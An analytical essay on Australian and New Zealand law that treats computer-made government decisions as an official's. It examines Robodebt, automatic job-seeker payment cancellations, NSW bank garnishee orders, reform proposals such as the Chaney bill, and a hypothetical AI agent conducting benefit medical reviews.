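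Sales suggests that courts could select pilot cases or use group litigation. English law limits challenges to an entire policy. Under *R (A)*, a 2021 UK Supreme Court ruling, the main question is whether officials could apply the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements will clearly lead to unlawful treatment in a material number of cases. A challenge to a rules-based system with a fixed error might meet that test fairly easily, because the system's rules show who will be affected. An opaque model would be harder to challenge in this way.

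A ruling against a large system could also cause serious disruption. English judges have said that the prospect of chaos would not deter them, but Sales finds it hard to identify cases in which a court granted an order it expected to cause chaos. He would let courts design orders that give an authority time to repair a generally effective system. This seems sensible for the system as a whole, but people who have wrongly lost their income may be unable to wait for the repair.

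### Compensation and personal fault

In Australia, an unlawful decision does not by itself entitle anyone to damages, whoever made it. The recipient of the suspended benefit might recover the missed payments through a new decision, but would need another legal claim, such as negligence, to recover bank fees or the cost of losing a home. The Robodebt settlement, which Huggins puts at at least A$1.8 billion, came from a class action. Deeming makes it clearer that a government official acted, but does not show that the official owed anyone a duty of care or breached it.

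Deeming is even weaker evidence of personal fault. Misfeasance in public office, the main civil wrong for the abuse of official power, generally requires that the official knew the act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. A court would have little reason to deem the Secretary to have had such knowledge, because the Secretary would then be liable for a state of mind the Secretary never had.

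Critics can still object that the law treats decisions as a Secretary's own when the Secretary had no practical way to check them. The Secretary may be unable to read the program's code, and another agency may run it. However, ministers have long answered for officials they have never met. A Secretary can also usually decide whether to use a program and what testing to require. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, Acts often prevent officials from delegating the power to arrange for a program's use, which keeps that choice with someone senior.

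It is therefore fair to hold the Secretary responsible for choosing to run the system, but less fair to blame the Secretary personally for an individual mistake that reasonable testing would not have revealed. The Secretary's involvement may also become purely formal. Koulu, writing about European policy, warns that human oversight of algorithms may become an "empty procedural shell" that helps to justify automation without protecting anyone's rights.

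### Answerability to Parliament

Parliament can question officials without a deeming provision. After *Pintarich*, for example, the tax office answered senators' questions about a letter, even though it had convinced the court that the letter was not a decision.

Deeming can make it clearer which official a committee should call. But that official is often a department head rather than the elected minister, whose answerability was part of the justification for the Carltona principle. The minister still answers for the department but may be tempted to refer awkward questions to the Secretary, whom Parliament named. Members also cannot ask about a program's decisions unless they know a program made them, and section 6A does not require anyone to report how many decisions the program makes.

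## What inquiries and audits found in systems already in use

A deeming provision names an official who answers for a computer's decisions. This helps the public only if the official or their staff look for errors and correct them. Investigators have examined several Australian systems closely enough to show whether that happened. Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act was in force during Robodebt and the penalties for job seekers described below. New South Wales had no similar provision for the program it used to collect unpaid fines from people's bank accounts.

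### Robodebt and income averaging

From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services, which then ran welfare payments, compared the earnings recipients had reported with their yearly income in tax records. If the figures did not match, it asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not supply enough evidence, the system divided the yearly income by 26 and used the result as the person's earnings for every fortnight.

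But the law based each payment on what the person had earned in that fortnight. AUSPUBLAW's *Administrative law and Centrelink's "robodebt" system* (2017) explains that the debt should have been calculated as the difference between what the department had paid for the fortnight and what the person should have received.

Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, loses the job, and claims a benefit for the other 16 fortnights of the year. Under simplified rules, the benefit is $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of fortnightly income above $100. The student earns $13,000 over the year, an average of $500 a fortnight.

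| While on the benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| **Income each fortnight** | $0 | $500 |
| **Correct benefit** | $600 | $400 |
| **Overpayment each fortnight** | $0 | $200 |
| **Debt over 16 fortnights** | $0 | $3,200 |

The student reported everything correctly and owes nothing, but averaging produces a debt of $3,200. The department could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $3,520, if someone had no reasonable excuse for failing to provide information.

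Averaging would give the right answer for someone who earned $500 every fortnight and hid it, but the program could not distinguish that person from the student. According to an article in LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, this in effect left recipients to prove whether they owed anything.

### The litigation and the money

In *Amato* (2019), the government agreed that such a debt was unlawful, so the court did not have to choose between competing arguments about the law. iTnews' *Federal Court bins Robodebt’s defective algorithm* reports that Justice Davies concluded the government had no proper basis for believing that Amato owed the alleged amount. The same month, the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on averaged income.

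*Prygodicz* was a class action for people who had received such debts. Level 27 Chambers, a group of barristers, explains that the main claim was for unjust enrichment, a claim that the government had to return money it had no right to keep. The claimants also sued for negligence, which the court called "something of a distraction". The parties settled for A$112 million, and only some categories of claimants received a share.

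The refunds and cancelled debts were worth much more. Information Age, a technology magazine, reported that the government had repaid $751 million, forgiven $268 million that people had not yet paid, and dropped claims worth $744 million on partly repaid debts. These sums total about $1.76 billion. The government still did not admit legal liability to the class. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another $475 million to settle an appeal that drew on evidence from the later Royal Commission.

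### Whether section 6A gave the scheme a legal basis

Under section 6A, a computer's decision could count as the Secretary's, but only the rules on income and overpayments could make the student owe $3,200. An article by BTW Media also distinguishes the power to decide by computer from proof of a particular debt.

The arguments in *Amato* support this reading. In submissions that Victoria Legal Aid published, Amato's lawyers argued that averaged tax data did not enable the department's "Compliance Officers" to establish a debt. They challenged the evidence that officers had used, so their argument did not depend on whether a computer had the authority to decide.

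Section 6A therefore seems to have played no part in justifying averaging, and repealing it would not have fixed the scheme. At most, it might have been an answer to the separate objection that nobody had made a decision in the cases the system processed without an officer.

### Who knew about the problem

The most thorough investigation was the Robodebt Royal Commission, which published its *Report* in 2023. A royal commission can compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. This one obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to a statement it issued. It recommended prosecutions in a sealed chapter, but could not convict anyone or award compensation.

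The commission found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the legislation. The next year's proposal to Cabinet still said that no change to the law was necessary. The commission recommended that future proposals include any legal advice on that point. Because an unfavourable draft is easier to ignore than a final opinion, it also recommended that the social services department either finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why it had not.

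The Goulburn Post reported that the commission also thought one minister, Christian Porter, should at least have told his department to give him any legal advice it had on the scheme's legislative basis. The commission accused another, Alan Tudge, of using the media to discourage criticism.

Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunal members rejected income averaging in many appeals while the scheme was running. The department could correct the individual debt and keep using the method for everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended creating a system to bring significant rulings to senior officials' attention, and publishing the important ones.

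The commission concluded that the scheme's "probable illegality" was apparent by early 2017, a finding the Australian Government quoted in its response. Averaging continued for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman also investigated the scheme in 2017, and the commission later recommended that department heads have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman's investigations.

Someone was legally responsible for these decisions throughout, but section 6A did not require that person to check whether the method was lawful. The people who received warnings also had reasons to continue, including the savings the government expected. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission as calling the laws on automated decisions "piecemeal", with no standards for which decisions to automate.

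Questions of personal fault took longer to resolve. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) took almost three years to publish its report on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It considered separately whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corrupt conduct, which attribution under section 6A could not determine.

### Job seekers and the change from "must" to "may"

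The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly miss appointments or other requirements. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations is responsible for the policy. Before the most serious penalties apply, staff at Services Australia decide whether the person had a reasonable excuse. The heaviest penalty, cancellation, costs the person four weeks of income and requires them to apply again.

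Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act said the Secretary "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed to meet requirements without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether the penalty was appropriate, for example if someone had missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon.

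The computer system still cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an officer recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that the officers had not considered the additional question either. Between April 2022 and July 2024 the agencies made 985 cancellations of this kind, affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with about 16% of people using the employment service over much the same period, according to the Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025).

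The Ombudsman noted that section 6A treats a computer's decisions as the Secretary's, but still concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. On this view, a deeming provision supplies a decision-maker but not the judgement that the law requires. This is the closest any of these investigations came to addressing whether such a provision also attributes a thought process to the deemed decision-maker.

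The finding has limited legal authority. The Ombudsman can investigate without a complaint and can give an opinion that an agency acted contrary to law, but cannot set a decision aside. A human had also decided part of each case, so the Ombudsman did not have to say whether a program could ever exercise the whole discretion. The Ombudsman accepts in its own guide that courts have not clearly settled whether a person must exercise every discretion.

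### How the mistake survived for two years

The employment department had asked for the change to the law and believed the new wording would support existing practice. Its policy staff thought the department's lawyers understood how the automated system worked, while the lawyers thought the policy staff understood what the new wording meant. Nobody seems to have compared the wording with how the system worked.

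In April 2021, Services Australia staff asked about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss the draft with the department. The two agencies met four days later, and the department repeated that it did not intend to change any processes. The Ombudsman found no record of further concerns from Services Australia. The bill reached Parliament a month later.

The agencies' routine checks were also unlikely to find the mistake. Services Australia checked whether decisions followed the law and policy, but its staff assumed that automatic cancellations complied. The department tested whether its software followed its business rules, the written instructions that the programmers had worked from. A program could pass that test even if the instructions no longer matched the Act.

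Such testing was still useful. The department's assurance work found other faults that had wrongly kept people in the harshest penalty stage, including one that an earlier repair had caused. Those programs had departed from the department's own rules, so staff could find the faults by comparing the two.

Outside lawyers noticed the "may" problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The department took almost six weeks to ask for formal advice and received a draft in March 2024. The Secretary stopped the cancellations in July, almost ten months after the warning. The Ombudsman thought the department should have acted once it had the draft. By waiting, it left job seekers to bear the risk that their cancellations were unlawful.

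In this case the official named in the Act eventually used the power to stop the system. But the warning reached the department by chance, and the Secretary's legal responsibility had not led anyone to look for the problem in the previous 17 months.

The same 2022 Act required the Secretary to create a Digital Protections Framework, a set of rules for employment services on fairness, privacy, bias and similar matters. More than three years later, the Secretary had not done so. The department said it was waiting for the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman reasonably replied that the department could have made the rules and revised them later. Officials can therefore fail to perform a legal duty, as well as leave a correction power unused, at least when Parliament sets no deadline.

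### The agencies' response

The employment department accepted all seven of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's first recommendations, and Services Australia accepted the five that concerned it. By 1 December 2025, 604 people had received a total of A$872,964, an average of about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman did not consider this process fair, because people who wanted more had to find old records to prove losses that the agencies had caused.

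The consulting firm Deloitte's review of the computer system was more worrying than the original mistake. Deloitte concluded in June 2025 that it could not assure the integrity of the system's decisions. It found that the software had become unstable, that its logic did not match the legislation, and that current practices risked producing unlawful results.

The department has since restarted some penalties. In August 2026 its Secretary, Duggan, said in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under section 42AF(2) would remain paused, probably until early 2027. He repeated the government's commitment to human involvement and proper use of discretion "where required by law". That phrase would allow the department to automate any step for which it thinks the law does not require a person.

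Cancellations under a different section, for people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks, resumed on 26 October. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said that it began sending invitations to claim compensation the same month and was still considering comments on a draft of the Digital Protections Framework. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) objected that more than 80,000 payments had been cancelled under the resumed rules in a single year before the pause. This figure shows how many people another mistake could reach, though not how many of those cancellations were wrong.

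### Fines and bank accounts in New South Wales

Revenue NSW can recover an unpaid fine by issuing a garnishee order to the debtor's bank. The Fines Act gives this power to the Commissioner for Fines Administration, who may use it only if "satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. The Commissioner can delegate the power to public servants. The Act does not expressly allow a computer program to use the power.

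The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reports that the agency issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18. From January 2016, a program selected the debtors and sent banks an electronic file each night, typically with thousands of names. No official approved the orders. Some people found out about an order when they could not pay for groceries or a train ticket home.

Complaints about garnishee orders reached 220 in 2014–15. According to Information Age, the Ombudsman, Paul Miller, said that the people complaining did not know about the automation and were objecting to their emptied accounts. Revenue NSW made several changes while the Ombudsman's office was pressing it on fairness. It began telling banks to leave a minimum balance, and later excluded people whom a machine-learning model identified as likely to be vulnerable. Complaints fell to 40 in 2018–19.

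These changes did not settle whether the orders were legal. In December 2018 the Ombudsman formally suggested that Revenue NSW get outside legal advice. The agency decided this was unnecessary once it had added a human check, so the Ombudsman asked a senior barrister, James Emmett, for an opinion and published it with *The new machinery of government* in 2021. The New Daily (2021) reported his advice that a statutory function can belong only to "a someone" and not "a something".

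### One officer and thousands of green lights

In March 2019, Revenue NSW introduced a human check in which an officer received a single report covering everyone on the day's list. Green lights indicated, for example, that nobody was under 18 or known to be dead. If all the lights were green, the officer sent the whole list to the banks.

But the program had already used the same criteria to choose the names, so the lights were almost always green. They could reveal some coding errors, but not easily show that the criteria had left out something important about a debtor, such as a letter explaining why the money was in the account.

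Emmett thought this process had not fully solved the problem. Revenue NSW then added explanations to the report and a box for the officer to tick to confirm that they had read it and were satisfied. In May 2023 Emmett still considered the process unlawful. After the Ombudsman opened a new investigation, Revenue NSW consulted the state's Solicitor General, who disagreed with Emmett in August.

Both opinions accepted that an officer could approve many orders at once without opening each debtor's file, but said that the officer could not rubber-stamp the program's results. Emmett thought the officer had to consider, among other things, alternatives such as seizing property, whereas the Solicitor General thought the Act required the officer to consider much less.

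The Solicitor General also accepted that an officer might tick the box without reading the report, but expected a court to infer from the tick that the officer had read it. The ticked box is therefore useful evidence for Revenue NSW, but less useful to a debtor, because the debtor would have to prove what the officer was thinking at the time.

The Solicitor General reasoned in part that Parliament could not have wanted officers to consider alternatives in such a high-volume process. The Ombudsman warned against circular reasoning here, because the volume was so high partly due to automation. An agency should not be able to reduce its legal obligations merely by making more decisions.

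The Ombudsman nevertheless followed the Solicitor General's opinion. It found that Revenue NSW had acted contrary to law from January 2016 to March 2019, when no officer was involved. It found the agency's conduct in recovering fines over the next three years "wrong", because the system did not give officers a clear and complete basis for their decisions or properly record them. It made no adverse finding about the process used since March 2022.

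These are findings of maladministration, not court rulings, and both sets of lawyers thought the meaning of the Act was arguable. The Ombudsman did not investigate the design of the vulnerability model, which Revenue NSW had tested against its own staff's earlier judgements. The NSW Government said Revenue NSW would implement all the recommendations.

A provision like section 6A might have made the early orders the Commissioner's decisions and avoided much of this argument, but it would not have left anyone with money for groceries. That protection came from the minimum balance, which was introduced after years of complaints about hardship.

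### Assessments for aged care and disability support

The recent disputes over assessment tools concern results that follow the rules but may not meet the person's needs. Critics of the home-care tool introduced in 2025 objected that staff had too little discretion to override the level of support it produced. An assessment tool for disability support has drawn similar objections.

The correction rule in the Aged Care Act may not cover such results. The minister later agreed to human review in extenuating circumstances, which suggests that political pressure achieved something the rule could not. How much that review helps will depend on how officials interpret "extenuating", since a person may need more care than the assessment's questions can show. The criticism of these tools is mainly about their design and does not establish how often they get the level of support wrong.

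### Four causes of failure

Nearly the same deeming provision applied to Robodebt and the job-seeker penalties, and none applied to the early garnishee orders. The faults still differed in all three cases.

| System | What went wrong | Who brought it to light | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | The program used a method that could not prove a debt | Tribunals, advocates and people who went to court | Kept averaging until 2019, then repaid the money |
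| **Job-seeker penalties** | The law gained a discretion that the system and staff ignored | Outside lawyers advising on another matter | Paused cancellations almost ten months later |
| **NSW garnishee orders** | No official reached the required state of satisfaction | The NSW Ombudsman | Added a human check and revised it over three years |
| **Aged care assessments** | Staff had little room to correct an unsuitable result | Critics of the tool | Agreed to human review in some circumstances |

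Testing the software against its specification would have done little to reveal any of these faults, because the programs mostly did what officials had asked. Someone had to compare the specification with the Act, or with what was happening to people. That takes a lawyer or programmer who understands both the law and the program, and the employment department's experience shows how easily each profession can assume that the other has done the work.

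A lack of monitoring made the other faults last longer. Tribunal members, frontline staff and complainants often had the relevant information well before anyone with the power to stop the system acted on it. Naming a responsible official gives them someone to tell, but they also need a way to reach that official, and the official needs a reason to listen.

These cases overrepresent failures in automated government, because investigators usually begin with complaints, leaked documents or a scandal, and rarely spend months on a program that pays people correctly. If a Secretary worried about legal responsibility and had a faulty program fixed before its launch, probably no inquiry would record it. The cases can show that making an official legally responsible does not always prevent serious errors, but not how often it does.

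## Safeguards proposed for deemed decisions in Australia

Most Australian reform proposals would keep deeming provisions and add duties, such as telling people about automation, testing programs and letting officials overrule the programs' decisions. Lawmakers, agencies and critics think such safeguards are missing when an Act only names an official as the decision-maker. Few are law yet. The main exception is a duty to disclose automated decisions in privacy policies, which starts on 10 December 2026.

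### Recommendation 17.1

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended that the government "consider legislative reform to introduce a consistent legal framework" for automation in government services (recommendation 17.1). It said that people should have a clear path to review, that departments should explain on their websites, in plain language, how their automated decisions work, and that agencies should make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated systems, including for fairness, bias and ease of use (recommendation 17.2).

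A deeming provision helps with only the first of these aims, review. It gives outsiders no way to find a fault like income averaging before the program sends out debts. In its November 2024 consultation paper, the Attorney-General's Department accepted that an unlawful system can cause people considerable harm before a complaint or court case stops it. The department cited the legal scholars Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray, who argue for safeguards at every stage, from design to review. It thought such safeguards could also divide the work of finding errors more fairly between agencies and the people affected.

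### The consultation of 2024 and 2025

The consultation ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. Most of the department's nine questions were about transparency and about safeguards before, during and after a decision. The department also asked whether some uses should be exempt and whether riskier uses need stronger rules. It did not ask who should count as the decision-maker or whether programs should exercise discretion at all.

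The table sets out the main options. The department identified most of the costs itself.

| Safeguard | Gap it would fill | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice with each decision** | People may not know that a program decided their case | People may ignore notices if they receive too many |
| **Published business rules** | Outside experts cannot compare the program with the Act | Fraudsters could exploit the rules, and some AI systems have no such rules to publish |
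| **Risk assessment before launch** | Most deeming provisions do not require anyone to look for faults first | It may duplicate existing assessments |
| **Regular audits and updates** | A program can fall behind changes in the law | Auditors must understand both the law and the software |
| **Referral to a human** | A program may not recognise unusual circumstances | It adds delay, with no benefit if the law allows only one result |
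| **Duty to consider a substituted decision** | An official may leave a known error in place | Decisions become less final |
| **Statement of reasons** | Deeming shows who must explain a result but does not supply the explanation | It may duplicate existing rights to reasons |

One version of human referral would let programs make only favourable decisions and send possible refusals to an official, similar to the rule for veterans' claims. The suspension over the misfiled form would then have gone to an official, who might have looked for the form but would have made the same mistake if they trusted the file.

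The department also considered protecting people who rely on a wrong decision. Deeming does not protect them, because an official may be able to replace a favourable decision after someone has spent the money. Some existing laws require an agency to waive an overpayment if the person received it in good faith and repaying it would cause severe hardship, and a similar rule for automated decisions would address this problem.

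### What respondents wanted

The Attorney-General's Department received 41 public submissions and 20 survey responses, and held eight roundtables and three bilateral discussions. Its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) lists disability and welfare advocates, legal aid bodies, business groups, unions and government agencies among the participants.

Only 20 people answered the survey, so it is only a rough guide to public opinion. Thirteen already knew that agencies used automated systems to make decisions. At least 15 people rated each of seven measures very important, including review, human correction of errors, and notice at the time of the decision.

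Some respondents wanted the same rules for every agency and every type of decision, while others wanted rules that could vary. They also disagreed about whether automated systems should face stricter rules than human officials, though the Attorney-General's Department reported that nobody wanted more lenient ones. The second disagreement matters for deeming because a law that treats a program's output as an official's decision, and adds nothing else, largely applies the rules designed for people.

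The submissions and discussions showed broad support for human intervention, audits and clear explanations. Participants generally accepted exceptions for matters such as national security and law enforcement, but wanted them to be rare.

In its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025), the AIIA, a technology industry association, saw "enormous potential" for efficiency and accuracy but warned that poorly managed automation could undermine public trust. It called the consultation a critical chance to address both of the Royal Commission's recommendations.

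The *Submission to the Attorney-General Department consultation paper on ADM reform* argued that the department's consultation paper relied too heavily on legislation and neglected enforcement and accountability. Brookes, in *Govt urged to act on automated decision-making reform*, reported experts' concerns that the plan lacked foundational work and ambition. The employment department's long-overdue Digital Protections Framework shows that the objection about enforcement is strong.

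### The government's plans in 2026

In July 2026 the government made a framework for automated decisions one of its five AI safety priorities and asked the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Kate Chaney MP's *Chaney dubious about devil in the AI detail* (2026) records that ministers gave no date for the new measures. In September a spokesperson for the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland, said the department was still consulting. The government has said existing provisions will stay in force while it develops the framework.

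New legislation will probably continue to use deeming. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (updated March 2026) says that Acts typically make a person responsible for a system's decision by treating it as that person's. It also says that new provisions are expected to include transparency requirements and safeguards. Departments should seek advice from the Attorney-General's Department before they ask for a provision that might automate a discretion or an evaluative judgement, such as whether someone is a "fit and proper person". This guidance may improve new Acts, but it does not change the dozens already in force.

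The government has sought wider powers to automate judgement in the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people. iTnews reported in July that its NDIS bill would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations". The bill's explanatory memorandum defined these as including exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a state of mind. Parliament passed changes to the scheme in August.

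This wording goes well beyond section 6A, which lets a program make the Secretary's decisions but does not mention the Secretary's state of mind. If an Act expressly let a computer form the required state of mind, it would be hard to argue that Parliament had overlooked the issue. But the wording would not show that the program's judgement was sound. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, said that the bill needed much better safeguards and would make automated NDIS decisions harder to review.

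### The Chaney bill

Kate Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026 on 7 September. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reports that the bill would implement both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. Chaney told Parliament that the government had accepted recommendations to introduce a framework and establish a monitoring body. That slightly overstates the government's promise, which was only to consider these reforms.

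The bill would regulate automation that other laws authorise but would not itself authorise any, according to a machine-written summary on OPAX, a website that tracks Parliament. Section 6A would therefore still be needed to authorise automation, and its deeming provision would presumably still make the output the Secretary's decision. The bill would add duties for significant automated action, including risk assessments, notice and meaningful explanations.

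The bill's general ban on automating discretionary judgements would change existing law the most, because neither section 6A nor section 495A excludes such judgements. A program could still calculate a benefit, but it generally could not decide whether to suspend a payment where the Act provides that an official "may" do so. The bill allows exceptions, and the ban's protection would depend on how broad they are. Courts are often reluctant to read a later general Act as overriding an earlier specific one, so the bill might need clear words to limit the NDIS changes.

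Agencies would need staff to make the decisions that programs no longer could. They might instead ask Parliament to replace discretions with duties, as New Zealand has done for benefit reviews. The ban would then not apply, and the hospital patient would be no better off.

### Human override and outside checks

The bill would require that a human be able to override the program in high-risk uses. This might matter in areas such as aged care, where assessors enter information about a person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines the level of support. Until recently, assessors could not change a result they thought was wrong. A Senate inquiry heard that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review since the tool became mandatory in November 2025.

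In *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions*, the policy paper behind the bill, Chaney (2026) says that reviewers could only reassess the person and enter the new information into the same tool. Chaney says the same about NDIS appeals, in which a tribunal could order a new assessment but not set the level of support itself. A formal right of review may be of little use if the reviewer must accept the tool's result.

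Kate Chaney MP says in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), a statement on the bill's introduction, that the government's later fix for aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results. A general override power could be wider than that fix and the correction rules in many existing Acts, but it helps only if officials have the time and confidence to use it. The policy paper also proposed requiring a human to check high-risk decisions. The garnishee orders in New South Wales showed that an agency can satisfy such a requirement by having one officer check a list of green lights.

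The bill would also create a public register of systems and give the Commonwealth Ombudsman power to audit them. The government's current AI policy requires agencies to keep an internal register of AI uses and name an accountable official for each one. That register would not have included Robodebt, and Chaney points out that it leaves out most automated decisions, because the programs involved do not use AI.

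Audits could find an error before anyone complained, which the Ombudsman's investigations have often failed to do. The policy paper acknowledges that the Ombudsman would need more money and stronger powers. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* describes an earlier proposal to give the Ombudsman's investigators remote access to agencies' records. Remote access would make audits easier, but the Ombudsman still could not set a decision aside.

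The policy paper went further on openness, proposing that agencies publish the weights their systems use and the results of tests before launch. It accepted exceptions, such as when publication would help people manipulate the system. It also acknowledged that agencies might receive very many review requests, and suggested that some low-risk decisions need not carry review rights.

Chaney surveyed her constituents in Curtin, Western Australia, and received 761 responses. Nearly 85% wanted people to be told when a program had made a decision about them, and nearly 65% wanted agencies to publish how each system works. The survey covered one electorate and probably attracted people who already cared about the issue, so it cannot show what Australians in general think.

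Groups representing older and disabled people support the bill, but the government is unlikely to. Kate Chaney said she did not understand why the government's own reforms were taking so long. As of 7 September, the day she introduced the bill, OPAX lists it as before Parliament, with no recorded votes. None of the five other bills listed there under her name has become law.

### Disclosure on websites and in privacy policies

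In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, which oversees privacy and freedom of information, reported on how 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions were meeting their duties to publish information under the Freedom of Information Act. iTnews reports that only four said on their websites that they automated decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decisions without confirming that they made any, and none of the 23 published a policy or guidelines on how they used automation.

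Some of the other agencies may have had nothing to disclose, because the OAIC selected agencies that were authorised to automate decisions, whether or not they did. Even the four that disclosed their use of automation did not explain it clearly. The OAIC recommended that every authorised agency state whether it uses automation, for which decisions and under what principles.

The new duty in the Privacy Act is more specific and applies to businesses as well as agencies. It covers an organisation that has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. As techpartner.news' *OAIC seeking input on incoming automated decision-making obligation* explains, the duty applies only if the program uses personal information about the individual and the decision could reasonably be expected to affect their rights or interests significantly.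 The organisation's privacy policy must describe the kinds of information the program uses and the kinds of decision involved.

The duty can apply even when an official makes the final decision, so it covers some programs that deeming provisions do not. The OAIC reads "computer program" broadly to include chatbots and even word-processing tools. The duty might therefore apply when an officer uses a chatbot to summarise an applicant's evidence, depending on how closely the summary relates to the decision. The OAIC sought views on these terms in its *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) and published further material, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), in September.

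Agencies may end up publishing similar information in several places. In May the Attorney-General's Department (2026) commented on how proposed freedom of information guidance would fit with the privacy duty and the planned framework. A single public register would be easier to search than dozens of privacy policies, but the register depends on legislation Parliament has not passed.

The privacy duty also does not require the department to notify each affected person individually. The person whose form went to the wrong file could learn from the privacy policy that the department uses its records to suspend benefits by computer, but the letter stopping the payment could still name only the Secretary.

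## Whether the statutes cover AI agents

Most deeming provisions probably apply to AI agents, because they refer to a "computer program" or an "automated electronic system" without limiting how it works. It is less clear whether they cover everything an agent does. A program written to suspend payments can do little else, but an agent given the same job might also request records, weigh evidence and pass work to other agents.

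### A backlog of medical reviews

The New Zealand Parliament brought new rules on medical evidence into force on 30 November 2026 for people who receive benefits because they have a health condition or disability, or because they care for someone. The person must send the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) updated evidence by a set date, unless an exception applies, such as a condition that will last indefinitely. If the evidence does not arrive, MSD "must suspend" the benefit, usually along with most of the person's other benefits. After eight weeks it must cancel them.

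Suppose MSD falls behind and tells an AI agent to clear the backlog. This is hypothetical, since MSD says it does not use generative AI in its automated decisions. One client receives the Supported Living Payment, for people whose capacity for work is permanently and severely restricted. The agent takes four steps:

1. It finds no current certificate on the file and asks the client's clinic for records.
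2. The clinic sends a doctor's letter instead of a certificate. The letter describes the condition and says that the client cannot work and is unlikely to improve soon. The agent rejects it as too vague about how long the condition will last.
3. When the deadline passes, the agent suspends the payment.
4. It passes part of the job to a second agent, which works out which of the client's other benefits must stop and suspends those too.

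### Whether an agent is a "computer program"

An agent usually consists of a language model and the software that runs it, gives it instructions and connects it to tools such as email and databases. Section 101B of Australia's National Health Act, as AustLII reproduces it, uses the phrase "the operation of a computer program". An agent's results fit that phrase even if the model itself is considered a set of numbers and not a program, because software has to run the model and carry out its actions. New Zealand's phrase "automated electronic system" fits an agent even more easily.

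The age of the Australian provisions probably does not prevent them from covering AI agents, although nobody in Parliament in 2001 was thinking of such agents. Sales notes that courts treat an Act as "always speaking", which generally allows its words to cover later inventions. The best authority for a narrower reading is Lady Justice Asplin's remark in *Marano* that section 103 of the UK's Finance Act 2020 was not meant to authorise AI. An Australian court could read "computer program" just as narrowly, but it would have to distinguish AI from other software, which the Acts do not do.

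The requirement of control may cause more trouble. MSD may approve only a system it controls, and most of the Australian provisions have a similar condition. An agency can start, stop and instruct an agent, which may be enough, but the agency may rent the underlying model from a supplier that can alter or withdraw it. The agency could show control more easily if its contract barred the supplier from changing the model without the agency's consent. British benefits law raises a related problem because it requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation. Counsel's *Good decision making* points out that Parliament passed that rule long before large language models were in mainstream use.

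### Testing the four steps

Section 363A of New Zealand's Social Security Act covers related actions as well as decisions. It is broad enough to cover all four steps, so whether it does largely depends on what MSD has approved. MSD's July 2026 notice in the New Zealand Gazette, on reviews of two benefits for children's carers, allows the system to apply exceptions, continue the benefit of a client who confirms online that nothing has changed, and suspend the benefits of clients who "do not respond". The table assumes that MSD approves the agent for medical reviews in similar words.

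| What the agent does | What the step is in law | Would the approval cover it? | Would the result bind MSD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requests records** | A statutory power if the clinic must comply, otherwise a related action | Not expressly | Probably, if the request is a necessary part of an approved task |
| **Rejects the letter** | A discretionary power that depends on MSD being "satisfied" | No | Only under a broader approval |
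| **Suspends the payment** | A decision, and compliance with a duty | Doubtful, because the client's clinic did respond | Yes, if the approval covers it, even if the agent made a mistake |
| **Uses a second agent** | Neither, but the second agent's suspensions are decisions | Only if both agents are part of the approved system | Not if MSD neither approved nor controlled the second agent |

In Australia, section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act would less clearly cover the request for records, because it deals with decisions and does not mention related actions. In New Zealand, the request raises a different problem because MSD must receive the evidence "from, or on behalf of," the client. If the agent obtains the letter directly from the clinic, MSD could have the evidence on file while the client has technically failed to provide it. A court would probably accept that the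 clinic was acting for the client, but the client would have lost income in the meantime.

Assessing the letter is the hardest step. MSD "may accept" other evidence instead of a certificate if it is satisfied that the evidence establishes everything a certificate would have to, and that accepting it is appropriate in the circumstances. MSD may also require a medical examination, or extend the deadline by up to 40 working days if the client makes contact in time and has a good reason. Parliament made suspension compulsory, but someone still has to choose between several lawful responses before the duty to suspend arises.

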